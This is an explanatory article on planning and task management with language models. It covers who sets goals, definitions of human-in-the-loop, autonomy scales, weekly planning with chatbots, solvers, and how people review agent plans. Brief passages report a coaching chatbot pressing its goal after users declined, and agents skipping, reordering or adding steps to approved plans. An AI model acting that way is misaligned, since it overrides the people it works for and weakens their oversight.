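# Planning and task management with language models: whether people or models direct the work

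## Who sets the goal, who makes the plan and who does the work

Planning and task management with language models means using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to work out what needs doing, break it into steps, order the steps and carry them out. The jobs range from drawing up a student's revision timetable to doing a week of repairs for a programmer who checks in occasionally. Usually a person chooses the goal and the model does some of the planning and work that follows. In a few systems, a model chooses the tasks and people do them.

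Directing a piece of work means setting a goal and priorities, planning the steps, approving the risky ones and deciding when to stop. A person can make some of these decisions and leave others to a model, sometimes without noticing.

### Agents, loops and decisions

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or send messages. A chatbot can draft an email to a caterer, while an agent with access to the mailbox can also send it, read the reply and negotiate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent slightly more broadly, as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment.

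At the lowest level, an agent does one assigned task by repeating a simple cycle, called the inner loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes this cycle as thinking, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding again, until some stop condition holds. For example, an agent looking for a room reads a venue's web page, fills in the enquiry form, learns that the hall has no free Saturdays and tries the next venue. *Harness Engineering* (2026) studied the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them for programming, and found a version of the cycle in all eleven. The core of the smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, fits on one page. It queries the model, runs the commands the model returns, adds the output to the conversation and repeats.

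The outer loop surrounds that one and consists of choosing goals, setting priorities, judging results and deciding what comes next. People can do this without a computer. For example, an organiser who learns that the room is no longer available and decides to move the date instead of looking for another room has completed the outer loop once.

Individual decisions can also be divided into planning and execution. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent Claude Code, defines planning decisions as those about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. Execution decisions are about how to carry out the task, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The distinction also applies to other work, though some decisions are harder to classify. Deciding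 what counts as done is the easiest planning decision to overlook. If an organiser tells an agent to arrange the catering, the agent has to decide whether 60 sandwiches and tap water are enough, which is a planning decision even though it looks like a detail. Delegation nearly always includes decisions like this, because whoever takes on a task must also make the decisions needed to finish it, including those nobody thought of.

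### One workshop, three arrangements

Take a one-day workshop for 60 people, with a hall, a lunch, two speakers, a registration form and a budget of €3,000.

In the most familiar arrangement, a person plans and asks a model for help. For example, an event organiser who has chosen a topic and a date asks a chatbot what people tend to forget. The chatbot returns a checklist. The organiser, who knows the venue, moves the projector up the list, deletes four items and asks for a draft invitation. The model has influenced the plan, perhaps a good deal, but nothing happens outside the chat window until the organiser acts.

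If the model has a mailbox, a calendar and a company card, it can do the work as an agent and stop for approval before paying for anything. The organiser sets the goal and the budget. The agent writes to twelve venues, drops those that can't seat 60, negotiates with the rest and comes back with one hall and a deposit to pay. The organiser has real power, since the agent can't spend the money without approval. But the agent has already narrowed the choice from twelve venues to one, and the organiser may never hear of a cheaper hall that was passed over because its manager took two days to reply.

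In model-directed work, a model runs the outer loop and people carry out the tasks it assigns. For example, someone might tell a model to get local teachers using a new curriculum, and the model might decide to hold a workshop for 60. It then draws up the plan and messages people, asking one to visit the hall and count the chairs and another to collect the name badges by four o'clock. The person counting chairs still makes execution decisions, such as which bus to take and whether to count a broken chair, but has no say in whether to hold the workshop and may not know about it. Something close to this has happened. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes an event in San Francisco, attended by 23 people, that four agents organised after choosing the goal themselves.

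| Decision | A person plans, a model helps | An agent works, a person approves | A model plans, people run errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Person | Person | Whoever started the system, in broad terms; the model makes it specific |
| Priorities | Person, perhaps swayed by the model's list | Person sets the limits; agent ranks the work inside them | Model |
| Steps | Person, often from a model's draft | Agent | Model writes the errands; each person works out how to do theirs |
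| Approval | Person, for everything | Person, at set points | Model accepts or rejects finished errands; its owner approves only where the system has a check for that |
| Stopping | Person | Agent reports that it has finished; person accepts that or calls the job off | Model declares the job finished; owner can switch it off; an errand-runner can only refuse an errand |

The three columns differ little in the goal row, because a person may have typed the opening request in all of them. They differ more in who sets priorities. With €3,000 to spend on a workshop, somebody has to choose between a better lunch and a second speaker, and whoever makes a dozen such choices has decided what kind of workshop it will be. The bottom row combines the power to stop the work with the power to judge the result. The owner of a model-directed system can stop it at any time, but the model still judges whether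 the workshop did its job.

### Conflicting uses of "human in the loop"

Developers often describe a system as having a "human in the loop". The phrase covers arrangements that differ in who has the power to decide, so it does not guarantee that the human makes the decisions.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are really "AI-in-the-loop". They compare a video recommender with software that assists a physician. People can correct the recommender when it shows something unsuitable, but the software weighs their feedback and picks the next video. In the clinic, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, the software warns about the diabetes, and the physician decides whether to change the prescription. They count only the recommender as human-in-the-loop. The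 physician has an AI in the loop, because the treatment would go ahead without the software. They also argue that accuracy may be enough to evaluate a recommender, but that an evaluation of the physician's software should include whether patients end up healthier.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. It reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and calls on a person only when risk, uncertainty or company policy requires it. When a person keeps the final authority and the AI assists, the paper uses the term "AI in the loop". By these definitions, the organiser with the checklist has an AI in the loop, while the organiser whose agent holds the company card is a human in the loop.

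Other authors use these terms differently. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies "human in the loop" to systems in which the AI supplies analysis and people make the final decision, which Cheng and Cheng call AI in the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses a stricter definition, in which a human-in-the-loop system takes no action without a person's approval. The workshop agent would not meet that definition, because it needs approval only for payments and can email venues without it.

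For agents, the most practical meaning is somewhere between these. With a human in the loop, the agent does the work and stops at set points for a person to approve, correct or choose. With a human on the loop, it works without stopping while a person watches and can interrupt. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses "on the loop" in a similar way. Buyers should ask which actions wait for a person, since neither label specifies this.

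One job can also contain both kinds of control. Natarajan and colleagues point out that a task a person has to lead usually contains smaller, well-defined pieces that software can run. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) puts the professional in charge of the larger task because planning decisions have legal and social consequences. An organiser can do the same by running the workshop personally and letting an agent chase late registrations.

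### The programmer's "outer loop"

"Outer loop" has a second meaning in software engineering, where it refers to the code that restarts an agent after it has stopped. *openJiuwen* (2026), a Huawei team's paper about its own agent software, calls each complete run of the inner loop a round of the outer loop. After each round, the software checks whether to begin another, based on signs that the task is complete, the resources left and any conditions the user has added.

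*Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder mechanism, a script Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025 that repeatedly feeds the same file of instructions to Claude Code. Each restart gives the agent a fresh memory, while the work so far stays on disk. An observer can't tell from a script like this who is in charge. Whoever wrote the file chose the goal and can quickly rewrite the file.

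Programmers' own statements blur these roles. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in June 2026, "I don't prompt Claude anymore." He said loops now do the prompting and are "kind of figuring out what to do". The second claim is much larger than the first. Lulla and colleagues distinguish the two with a classification, taken from the software engineer Addy Osmani, based on what the developer hands over. In a turn-based loop, the developer still reviews every turn. In a goal-based loop, the developer hands over the stop condition; in a time-based loop, the trigger that starts a run; and in a proactive loop, the prompt itself. A nightly restart therefore hands over little more than the decision about when to start. The programmer's outer loop starts to overlap with the outer loop of choosing goals and priorities only when the software writes the next instruction.

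### Two scales of control

Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and machines long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about underwater robots that a person operates from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the machine performs the whole task without help or direction. At successively higher levels in between, the computer offers options, recommends one, acts if the person approves, and acts and reports afterwards.

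Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both. He disputes that more automation must mean less control, as a single line of this kind suggests. The workshop gives his objection some support. An agent that writes to twelve venues and shows the organiser all twelve replies automates as much letter-writing as one that shows only the reply it selects, but it leaves the organiser far more of the choice.

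Feng and colleagues keep a single line but build it around the role of the user. They follow one request through five levels, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the same model, tools and computer throughout:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** The user edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any moment.
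- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads. It asks for preferences and expertise, and the user requests changes without making them directly.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It comes back for passwords, for obstacles it can't get past and for consequential actions.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

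Feng and colleagues hold the model and tools fixed because they argue that autonomy is something developers choose, so a very capable agent can still sit at level 1. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their scale to sort an organisation's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. The scale's role names are easy to confuse with those on another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside it. On that other scale the roles belong to the AI, and a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. The consultant on Feng and colleagues' scale is a person whom the agent calls on.

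The organiser who plans with a chatbot's help is an operator, and becomes a collaborator once they share a plan and divide the tasks with the chatbot. The organiser who only says yes or no to the deposit is an approver. If the agent had first asked what mattered most in a venue, the organiser would have been a consultant, so one question can move an arrangement down a level.

Model-directed work fits the scale badly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In the workshop story, that is the person who typed the line about the curriculum, who is an observer, or an approver if the system comes back with requests. The people counting chairs and fetching badges have no level because none of them is the agent's user. The agent could therefore rank as fully autonomous even if they worked all day.

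## How people plan their own work with a language model

People who plan their own week with a chatbot set the goals and do the work themselves. The model helps them decide what to do, when and in what order.

In its Economic Index of June 2026, Anthropic sorted conversations with Claude by what they produced. Of the conversations that produced plans or strategies, 44% were for work and 49% were personal. The personal plans were most often travel itineraries and workout schedules, while the work plans were mostly about starting a business or producing content. The category therefore covers much more than weekly planning. The index doesn't measure how many of these plans people carried out. Conversations about starting a business peak on weekends, which suggests that some people plan new work in their free time.

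### A week with 31 hours of tasks and 22 free hours

Weekly planning is a cycle in which people list everything on their mind, turn it into tasks, estimate how long each will take, rank them, put them in the calendar and review the result at the end of the week. Suppose the organiser from the workshop example does this on a Sunday evening, with 22 free hours in the week ahead.

The organiser starts by typing out whatever comes to mind: the grant report, the board on Wednesday, the dentist, a newsletter that looks dated. Only the organiser can supply this list, because a promise made on the phone leaves no text for a model to read. The model can then sort the items, merge duplicates and prompt the organiser about things people often forget, such as renewals and birthdays. The drawback is that people usually think of something to add when asked what else there is, so the list grows.

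The organiser then has to turn the heap into tasks. "Newsletter" could mean fixing a typo or commissioning a new design, and the organiser has to say which. According to goal-setting theory, a good goal is as specific and challenging as possible while remaining attainable. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), a randomised experiment with 543 people, tested three ways a chatbot can help people set such goals: guidance, suggestions and feedback. Guidance might be a question about what the finished newsletter should look like. A suggestion would propose an answer, and feedback would point out that the organiser's own answer is still vague. Guidance doesn't need a language model, and one of the five chatbots in the experiment followed a script. Models also split tasks very readily. Splitting fourteen tasks into five steps each makes a list of 70 lines, which is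 harder to face although it contains no more work.

Language models are weak at estimating how long tasks take. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for various technical tasks. On computer-security puzzles with recorded solving times, both models got the order broadly right but consistently overestimated the times. On software repairs, their estimates for long and short jobs were too similar. A personal task list adds another difficulty, since the model lacks information about how fast the user writes. It can usefully predict that a grant report will take longer than a set of slides, but the user has to remember how long the last report took.

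Models are also bad at estimating how long their own work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks and found that their estimates were four to seven times too long. The models predicted minutes for work they finished in seconds, so their estimates are a poor guide for an organiser planning an afternoon around a model's draft.

The organiser ends up with 14 tasks estimated to take 31 hours, nine hours more than the organiser has that week. The organiser asks the model to make the tasks fit, and it drops the four that look easiest to postpone.

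| Task | Estimate (hours) | Model's first proposal | Organiser's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant report, due Friday | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slides for the board, due Wednesday | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| VAT return, due Thursday | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Workshop programme | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Registration form | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hall booking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speaker briefing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to caterers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inbox | 2 | 2 | 1 |
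| Dentist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Website update | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Newsletter redesign | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit to mother | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **31** | **22** | **21** |

The proposal is sensible given the information the model has, but the organiser hadn't typed in that their mother comes out of hospital on Tuesday. Restoring the visit and the run adds four hours to the plan. The organiser makes room for them by postponing the registration form and writing only an outline of the programme, then cuts an hour from the time set aside for the inbox to leave some slack.

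The model can add up hours and suggest cuts, but which cuts are acceptable depends on what the organiser cares about and who would be let down. A tired organiser who accepts the first proposal every week lets the model set the priorities and may lose practice at setting them.

Scheduling turns the 21 hours into calendar entries. The organiser supplies the fixed appointments and says which tasks need a quiet morning. The model then finds slots so that the slides are finished by Tuesday evening and the grant report is written in two sittings before Friday. Mistakes at this stage do fairly little harm, because the person doing the tasks will notice them. A plan that an agent will carry out needs a more careful check beforehand.

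On Friday the organiser reports what happened. Suppose the work took all 22 hours, but the finished tasks had been estimated at only 17. The programme outline, the inbox and the calls to caterers are still not done. The model can calculate that tasks took about 1.3 times as long as planned, so 22 free hours next week have room for about 17 hours of estimated work. The organiser has to say whether the week was typical or whether something unusual, such as the grant website crashing, caused the delay.

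The model can also carry everything unfinished into the next week. The four hours left over from this week's plan and the ten that the organiser cut on Sunday add up to 14, which would fill more than three-quarters of next week's list before anything new arrived. Somebody has to delete tasks, so the organiser deletes the newsletter redesign.

### What happens when people try it

In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), Abbas, Wohn and colleagues recorded what people write to a planning chatbot. Twelve graduate students, nearly all in computer science, used PITCH, a GPT-4 chatbot in the workplace messaging app Slack, for 14 days in October 2024. PITCH started a conversation each morning to ask about the day's plans and another each evening to ask how they had gone, for a total of 336 conversations.

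The students did use PITCH to plan, setting out what they intended to do in an average of 40% of their turns in the morning conversations. Ten of the 12 took up at least one suggestion, and seven asked for advice or handed over part of the planning, such as putting their tasks into a numbered list. Five sent progress reports that PITCH hadn't requested, which Abbas and colleagues read as a sign that the students felt accountable to it. The paper takes its title from one of these reports, in which a student had finished three tasks and was "having lunch now". That morning PITCH had asked the same student for three tasks to delegate or defer, and the student had replied with a list of eight tasks for the day.

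Eleven students also refused a suggestion at least once, and about a third of the conversations ended with PITCH's last message unanswered. Many of the refusals happened because PITCH lacked private context. PITCH asked one student about a healthy snack for a hike, and the student explained that they were fasting. Another, who disliked breaking their flow, told it to stop generalising about productivity.

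Some of the trouble came from PITCH's instructions. In one of its two versions, the software picked a goal at random for each conversation, such as mindfulness or deep work. Students complied more often with this version than with the fixed one (10.5% of turns against 6.6%), but they also refused more often (3.7% against 1.2%). PITCH tended to keep pursuing its goal after a student had explained why they couldn't do it that day.

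The study is good evidence of how these conversations go, but weak evidence that they help. The students had volunteered to try a productivity agent, there was no comparison group without one, and the researchers counted what the students wrote rather than what they got done. The study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Abbas and colleagues accept that better instructions might fix some of the faults, but they expect other coaching chatbots to have similar faults.

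People with ADHD have a particular reason to want help with planning and managing tasks. In *Strategies to enhance engagement in CBT for adult ADHD*, a study about improving cognitive behavioural therapy, adults with ADHD and specialists considered managing overwhelming tasks, getting started, planning and prioritising to be among the most important skills. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) cites an analysis of 61 Reddit groups by Carik and colleagues, who found 20 ways neurodivergent people use language models, including for productivity.

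However, planning tools can make the problem worse. In *r/ADHD*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,379 time-management posts from the Reddit forum of that name. They found that tools often required the self-regulation they were meant to support, and that people felt guilty when a tool stopped working for them. The weekly review is an example, since the people who need it most may be the most likely to skip it.

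Tether 2.0, an assistant for software engineers with ADHD, takes over some of that upkeep. It breaks work into checklists, keeps the conversation history and summarises recent activity so that an engineer can pick up an interrupted task. In *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026), the only engineer with ADHD in the evaluation reported consistently positive experiences with staying focused and finishing tasks. The other, knowledgeable participants had only moderate expectations on both points. The positive result justifies a larger trial, but one engineer is too few to show that the tool works for people with ADHD in general.

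### Assistants that raise tasks unasked

A language model produces text only when something calls it, so an assistant that starts conversations needs a program to call the model, for example at scheduled times. Calendar access then gives the model something timely to mention, and stored memory lets it bring up what the person said weeks ago.

*Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025) describes a simple system. Each day it picked a random event from a participant's Google Calendar and, shortly before the event, messaged the participant to ask how they felt. GPT-4 then adapted a stress-reduction exercise written by experts.

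Other systems let the model decide whether there is anything to say. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined the code of several, including Leon and Sentient. Leon searches its memory and the current context for something worth raising, and may find nothing. It holds back if the user has just been talking to it, and waits longer before trying again if the user turns down a proposal. But a model first has to classify the user's reply as a refusal, and it could mistake "not today" for "never". In Sentient, a model weighs timing, priorities, earlier suggestions and preference scores before making contact. *A Life of Its Own* points out that a message can pass all these checks and still not be what the user wants at that moment.

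Suppose the organiser's assistant writes on Wednesday afternoon that the VAT return is due tomorrow and that the hours from five to seven are free. The assistant has chosen which of the 14 tasks gets attention and when, and the tasks it never mentions are easier to forget. It has taken over a small part of the outer loop, where someone decides what comes next, though the organiser can still say no and may well be grateful. Quiet hours limit when the assistant can do this but not which tasks it picks.

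Earlier research collected in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) suggests that people judge such messages by their timing, their usefulness and what else is going on, and that people keep more control when the assistant asks or explains before acting. The 20 participants in *ProAgent* (2025) preferred help they could act on, and found it less useful when a system only asked whether they needed help. Eighteen had never used an assistant of this kind, so these are mostly first impressions. The two findings are compatible if the assistant makes a specific proposal and waits for approval, as in the message about the VAT return.

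Better memory should lead to better proposals, but in tests cited by *P-ContextBench* (2026), even leading models struggled to infer people's preferences from subtle signals in long chat histories. Training can help. *PEARL* (2026) trained an agent on repeated clashes in synthetic calendars, where it had to learn which events a user would rather keep. This cut the average error rate by 55% compared with the best alternative.

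Researchers have begun to build tests closer to daily life. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) starts from logs that real people kept of their food, work, exercise and bedtimes, and adds synthetic data. *PDEU-Bench* (2026) has 214 planning tasks from 12 everyday domains and includes revising a plan after feedback, which earlier tests seldom covered. Revision matters for weekly planning because a plan made on Sunday may be out of date by Tuesday.

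### Leaving the schedule to a solver

A solver is a program that searches systematically for the best solution that obeys a set of rules. Solvers are reliable but hard for beginners to use, because someone has to write the rules in a formal language. In April 2025, MIT News' *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* described a method called LLMFP, in which a person states the problem in ordinary words, a language model translates it into formal rules, and a solver finds the plan.

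*Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024) describes how a language model can plan with the help of a solver. The model first identifies the goal, the decisions to make and the constraints. It then lists the details of every variable and writes code that states the problem for the solver. After the solver runs, the model puts the result into a readable form and checks its earlier steps. If it finds a mistake, it corrects that step and continues from there, up to five times.

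For the organiser's week, let *h* be the estimated hours for a task and *v* the value the organiser gives it. Let *x* be 1 if the task stays in the week and 0 if it goes. The solver then looks for the choice that

maximises *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*₁₄*x*₁₄, while keeping *h*₁*x*₁ + *h*₂*x*₂ + … + *h*₁₄*x*₁₄ ≤ 22.

Tasks with a deadline this week have *x* fixed at 1. Fourteen tasks allow only 2¹⁴, or 16,384, selections, so a computer could try them all. Assigning tasks to particular hours creates far more combinations, which makes a solver more useful. The organiser still has to supply the values. If the visit to the hospital patient has a low *v*, the solver may drop it and still return the best answer to the problem as stated.

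Unstated rules are another source of error. In one of the nine test problems, a coffee company has to buy, roast and ship beans as cheaply as possible. Unless the model adds the rule that shipments can't be negative, the solver may lower the total cost by planning negative shipments. When Hao and colleagues removed the step in which the model works out the goal and constraints, GPT-4o's share of optimal plans on this problem fell from 64.7% to 8.6%. The organiser's unstated rules might include leaving time for lunch and not scheduling calls to caterers during a dental appointment.

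MIT News reported an 85% success rate for the method across the nine problems, against 39% for the best baseline. The first figure matches the paper, which reports 83.7% with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second looks like a mistake. The paper's results put the best baseline, OpenAI's o1-preview planning without a solver, at about 46%. The method beat it by 37.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and 40.7 with Claude, and 39 is the average of those margins. The advantage is large either way, but it depends on a clear and complete description of the problem, which people rarely give when describing their own week.

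Newer models do better without a solver, at least on small problems. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems, including factory jobs, nurse rosters and university timetables, many of industrial size. They banned tools and written-out reasoning, so each model had to begin its answer with the first line of the schedule. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a valid schedule in 55.9% of cases, and the average across models was 15.2%. On a subset of 470 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 84.0% with plain descriptions to 61.5% when the same problems came with new names, phrasing and order.

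The problems most like planning a personal week were rosters for 25 nurses over seven days, with about 30 constraints each. GPT-5.5 solved all 80 of these when they were plainly worded, while six of the other models solved none. Across all the plainly worded problems, its typical valid schedule was only 4.3% worse than the best known, though a few very bad ones raised the average gap to 747%. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and a chatbot in ordinary use can reason at length and run code, so a current model should easily handle the organiser's 14 tasks.

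For harder schedules, a solver helps only if the model can state the problem correctly. Sharma and Sharma also had nine of the models write code to solve the 470 reworded problems. GPT-5.4's share of valid schedules rose from 8.5% to 39.6%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 10.9% to 6.0% and Llama 3.3's from 10.2% to 0.6%.

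## Drawing up a plan together and reviewing it before the agent starts

Many systems let a person check an agent's plan before the agent starts, because it can otherwise turn mistakes into bookings and payments before anyone notices. Engineers call this plan-then-execute. The model breaks a request into subtasks and records which subtasks depend on others. A person reads the plan and edits it or asks for changes, and one or more agents then carry out the version the person accepts. When the person and the model both write and edit the plan, the process is called co-planning.

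### How one wrong step spoils the rest

Suppose the organiser asks an agent to arrange the workshop, and the agent proposes five steps. In the graph below, an arrow means that a step needs the result of the one before it.

```
              ┌─> 2. Hall ───┐
1. Headcount ─┤              ├─> 4. Money left ─> 5. Speakers
              └─> 3. Lunch ──┘
```

Computer scientists call this a directed acyclic graph, because the arrows have a direction and never lead back to an earlier step. The agent can book the hall and order lunch at the same time, but it can't make the speakers an offer until it has both bills.

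In step 1, the agent is to count the rows on the registration form, which has 45. But some people listed colleagues on their own row, and 60 people are coming.

| Step | Instruction | Result with 45 | Result with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Headcount | Count the rows on the registration form | 45 people | 60 people |
| 2. Hall | Book a hall with that many seats | €600 | €800 |
| 3. Lunch | Order that many lunches at €20 | €900 | €1,200 |
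| 4. Money left | Subtract both bills from €3,000 | €1,500 | €1,000 |
| 5. Speakers | Offer each of the two speakers half of what is left | €750 each | €500 each |

Every result is wrong even though the agent follows every instruction correctly. If the organiser finds out after the speakers have accepted, a bigger hall and 15 more lunches bring the total to €3,500, which is €500 over budget. A mistake in step 5 would have affected only the speakers. An organiser with five minutes to review the plan should therefore spend most of that time on step 1, and checking the subtraction in step 4 won't help.

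Newer models write fewer faulty plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three models plan answers to the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini only five. Most of the faults were in the connections between steps, such as a missing arrow or a result named differently in two steps, and the overall logic was usually sound. A better model may still make the headcount mistake, because that plan is well-formed but lacks a fact about how people filled in one particular form.

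### Three choices in editing a plan

He, Kim and colleagues sort the ways of changing a plan by mode, scope and level.

Mode is how the person makes the change. In a structural edit, the organiser changes the graph directly, for example by deleting a step or drawing an arrow. In a semantic edit, the organiser writes an instruction such as "order lunch for the speakers too" and the model works out what to change.

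Scope is how much of the plan the feedback covers. Global feedback lets the model rewrite the whole plan. With targeted feedback, the organiser selects a part, such as the lunch step, and the model rewrites only that. If *P* is the plan and *S* the selected part, the new plan is

*P*′ = planner(*S*, feedback) ⊕ (*P* \ *S*),

where *P* \ *S* is everything outside the selection and ⊕ means fitting the rewritten part back in. The new lunch step still has to take in a headcount and give out a bill, or step 4 has nothing to subtract.

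An edit's level depends on whether it makes one change to the graph or several. Adding a step is a low-level edit. Splitting "Lunch" into "choose a caterer" and "place the order" is a high-level edit, because it replaces one step with two and reconnects the arrows. The person can make the split by hand or leave it to the model.

To see whether the less common options help, the team built two versions of a planning tool. The basic version offered global feedback and low-level edits, and the full version added targeted feedback, merging and splitting. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab, who all used language models at least daily, tried both. With each version, they answered four questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Each question came with a draft plan that could contain errors, and participants had to revise it and produce the correct answer.

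The extra options made editing feel easier but did not improve the plans. Participants rated the mental effort of editing the graph at 3.9 out of 7 with the full version and 4.4 with the basic one. With the full version, they needed slightly fewer rounds of editing and running (3.4 against 3.6) but performed more operations (45 against 30). They took about eight minutes per question with either version. They got 63.5% of the answers right with the full version and 71.2% with the basic one. The difference is four answers out of 52, and the study was too small for significance testing, so these results do not establish that the extra options do harm.

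Participants rarely kept to one kind of edit. They typically requested a large change in a written message and then fixed the details by hand. Ten of the 13 tidied the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. Their written feedback was almost all commands, such as to split a step, and only nine of 178 messages mainly described what was wrong. One participant compared rewriting the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear of ruining the parts that worked.

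That fear was probably exaggerated. In a separate test, the team made 1,150 broken versions of 200 good plans and told a model how to repair each one. Global rewriting left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged, on average, for every type of repair. It also had the best results when the team ran the repaired plans for mathematics problems: 84.0% gave the right answer. With targeted rewriting, the figure was 54.5% when the model saw only the selected part and 65.7% when it could also see the rest. In a fourth method, the model wrote a list of small edits for the software to apply in order. The figure was 55.3%, partly because an error in an early edit could cause errors in later ones.

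The instructions in this test named the exact step to change, and few people are that precise after an hour of editing. An organiser who knows what is wrong should show the model the whole plan, even to fix one step.

The sessions with people lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours. Early on, participants often recalculated results and inspected each step's output. Later, as they tired, they accepted answers that looked plausible.

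### Misplaced trust in plausible plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether taking part in the planning makes people better judges of a plan. They recruited 347 people online and, after exclusions, had 248 in four groups of 60 to 64. Participants used an assistant running on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a simulation where no real money moved. One group left both the plan and its execution to the assistant, a second could correct the assistant's actions, a third could edit its plans, and a fourth could do both.

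All participants worked through the same six tasks in random order. The researchers had rated the supplied plans from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as deserving trust. Participants allowed to edit a plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. For each action, those allowed to make corrections could approve it, send feedback or choose a different one. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

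| Task | Rating of supplied plan | People who trusted it, in the two groups that couldn't edit | Average rating after editing, in the other two groups | Correct results, assistant alone | Correct results, person involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
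| Weekday alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | 5 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

The paper's abstract says that users "can easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. "Mistrust" here has to mean misplaced trust, rather than its usual sense of too little trust. Between 79% and 97% of people trusted the flawed plans, almost exactly the same range as for the correct ones, and the introduction says that plausible plans can mislead users into trusting an agent that is wrong.

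The currency plan shows how hard a flaw can be to see. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both trades under one main step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with the details of each below it. This reads well, but the software turned each main step into a single action, so the assistant made only the first trade. The participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but most of those who could edit the plan didn't split the step, which would have fixed it.

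The credit card plan is a less convincing example of misplaced trust. The researchers marked it down because it had no step for finding the full card number, but they still counted 78% of the assistant's unaided attempts as correct.

Editing slightly improved the currency plan but worsened the repair plan and all three plans that were already correct. Correct results on the alarm task also fell. Across the six tasks, people who took part in both stages got 56% right, compared with 54% for the assistant alone. Taking part was more demanding and left people less confident. It didn't improve their judgement of the plans either. Every group judged about half the plans correctly, the same score they would have got by trusting all six without reading them.

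Plan quality still mattered. Plans with a final rating of 1 or 2 led to a correct result only 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for plans rated 3 or 4 and 66.7% for those rated 5. Even a plan rated 5 isn't enough if the assistant carries it out badly. For the Japan trip, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan couldn't have caught this mistake, but approvals during execution are meant to catch mistakes of this kind. People who could correct the assistant's actions got the trip right 22% to 23% of the time, against 3% to 6% for the others.

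GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and a current agent would bungle far fewer good plans. People's readiness to trust a tidy plan may not have changed as much. But the stakes were low, as participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan and each correct result. The three riskier tasks were also the three with flawed plans, so the study can't show whether people judge plans differently when more is at stake.

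### Plans an agent may ignore and plans it can't

Even after a person approves a good plan, the agent may not follow it. The plan is usually just advisory text in the agent's instructions, so the agent may skip steps, reorder them or add its own.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by four models to repair software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. The team scored each attempt with the formula

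compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it carried out in the planned sequence. Fidelity drops below 1 when the agent adds phases that were not in the plan. An agent that finds the code and fixes it without testing scores ½ for coverage, ½ for order and 1 for fidelity, for an overall score of 0.63.

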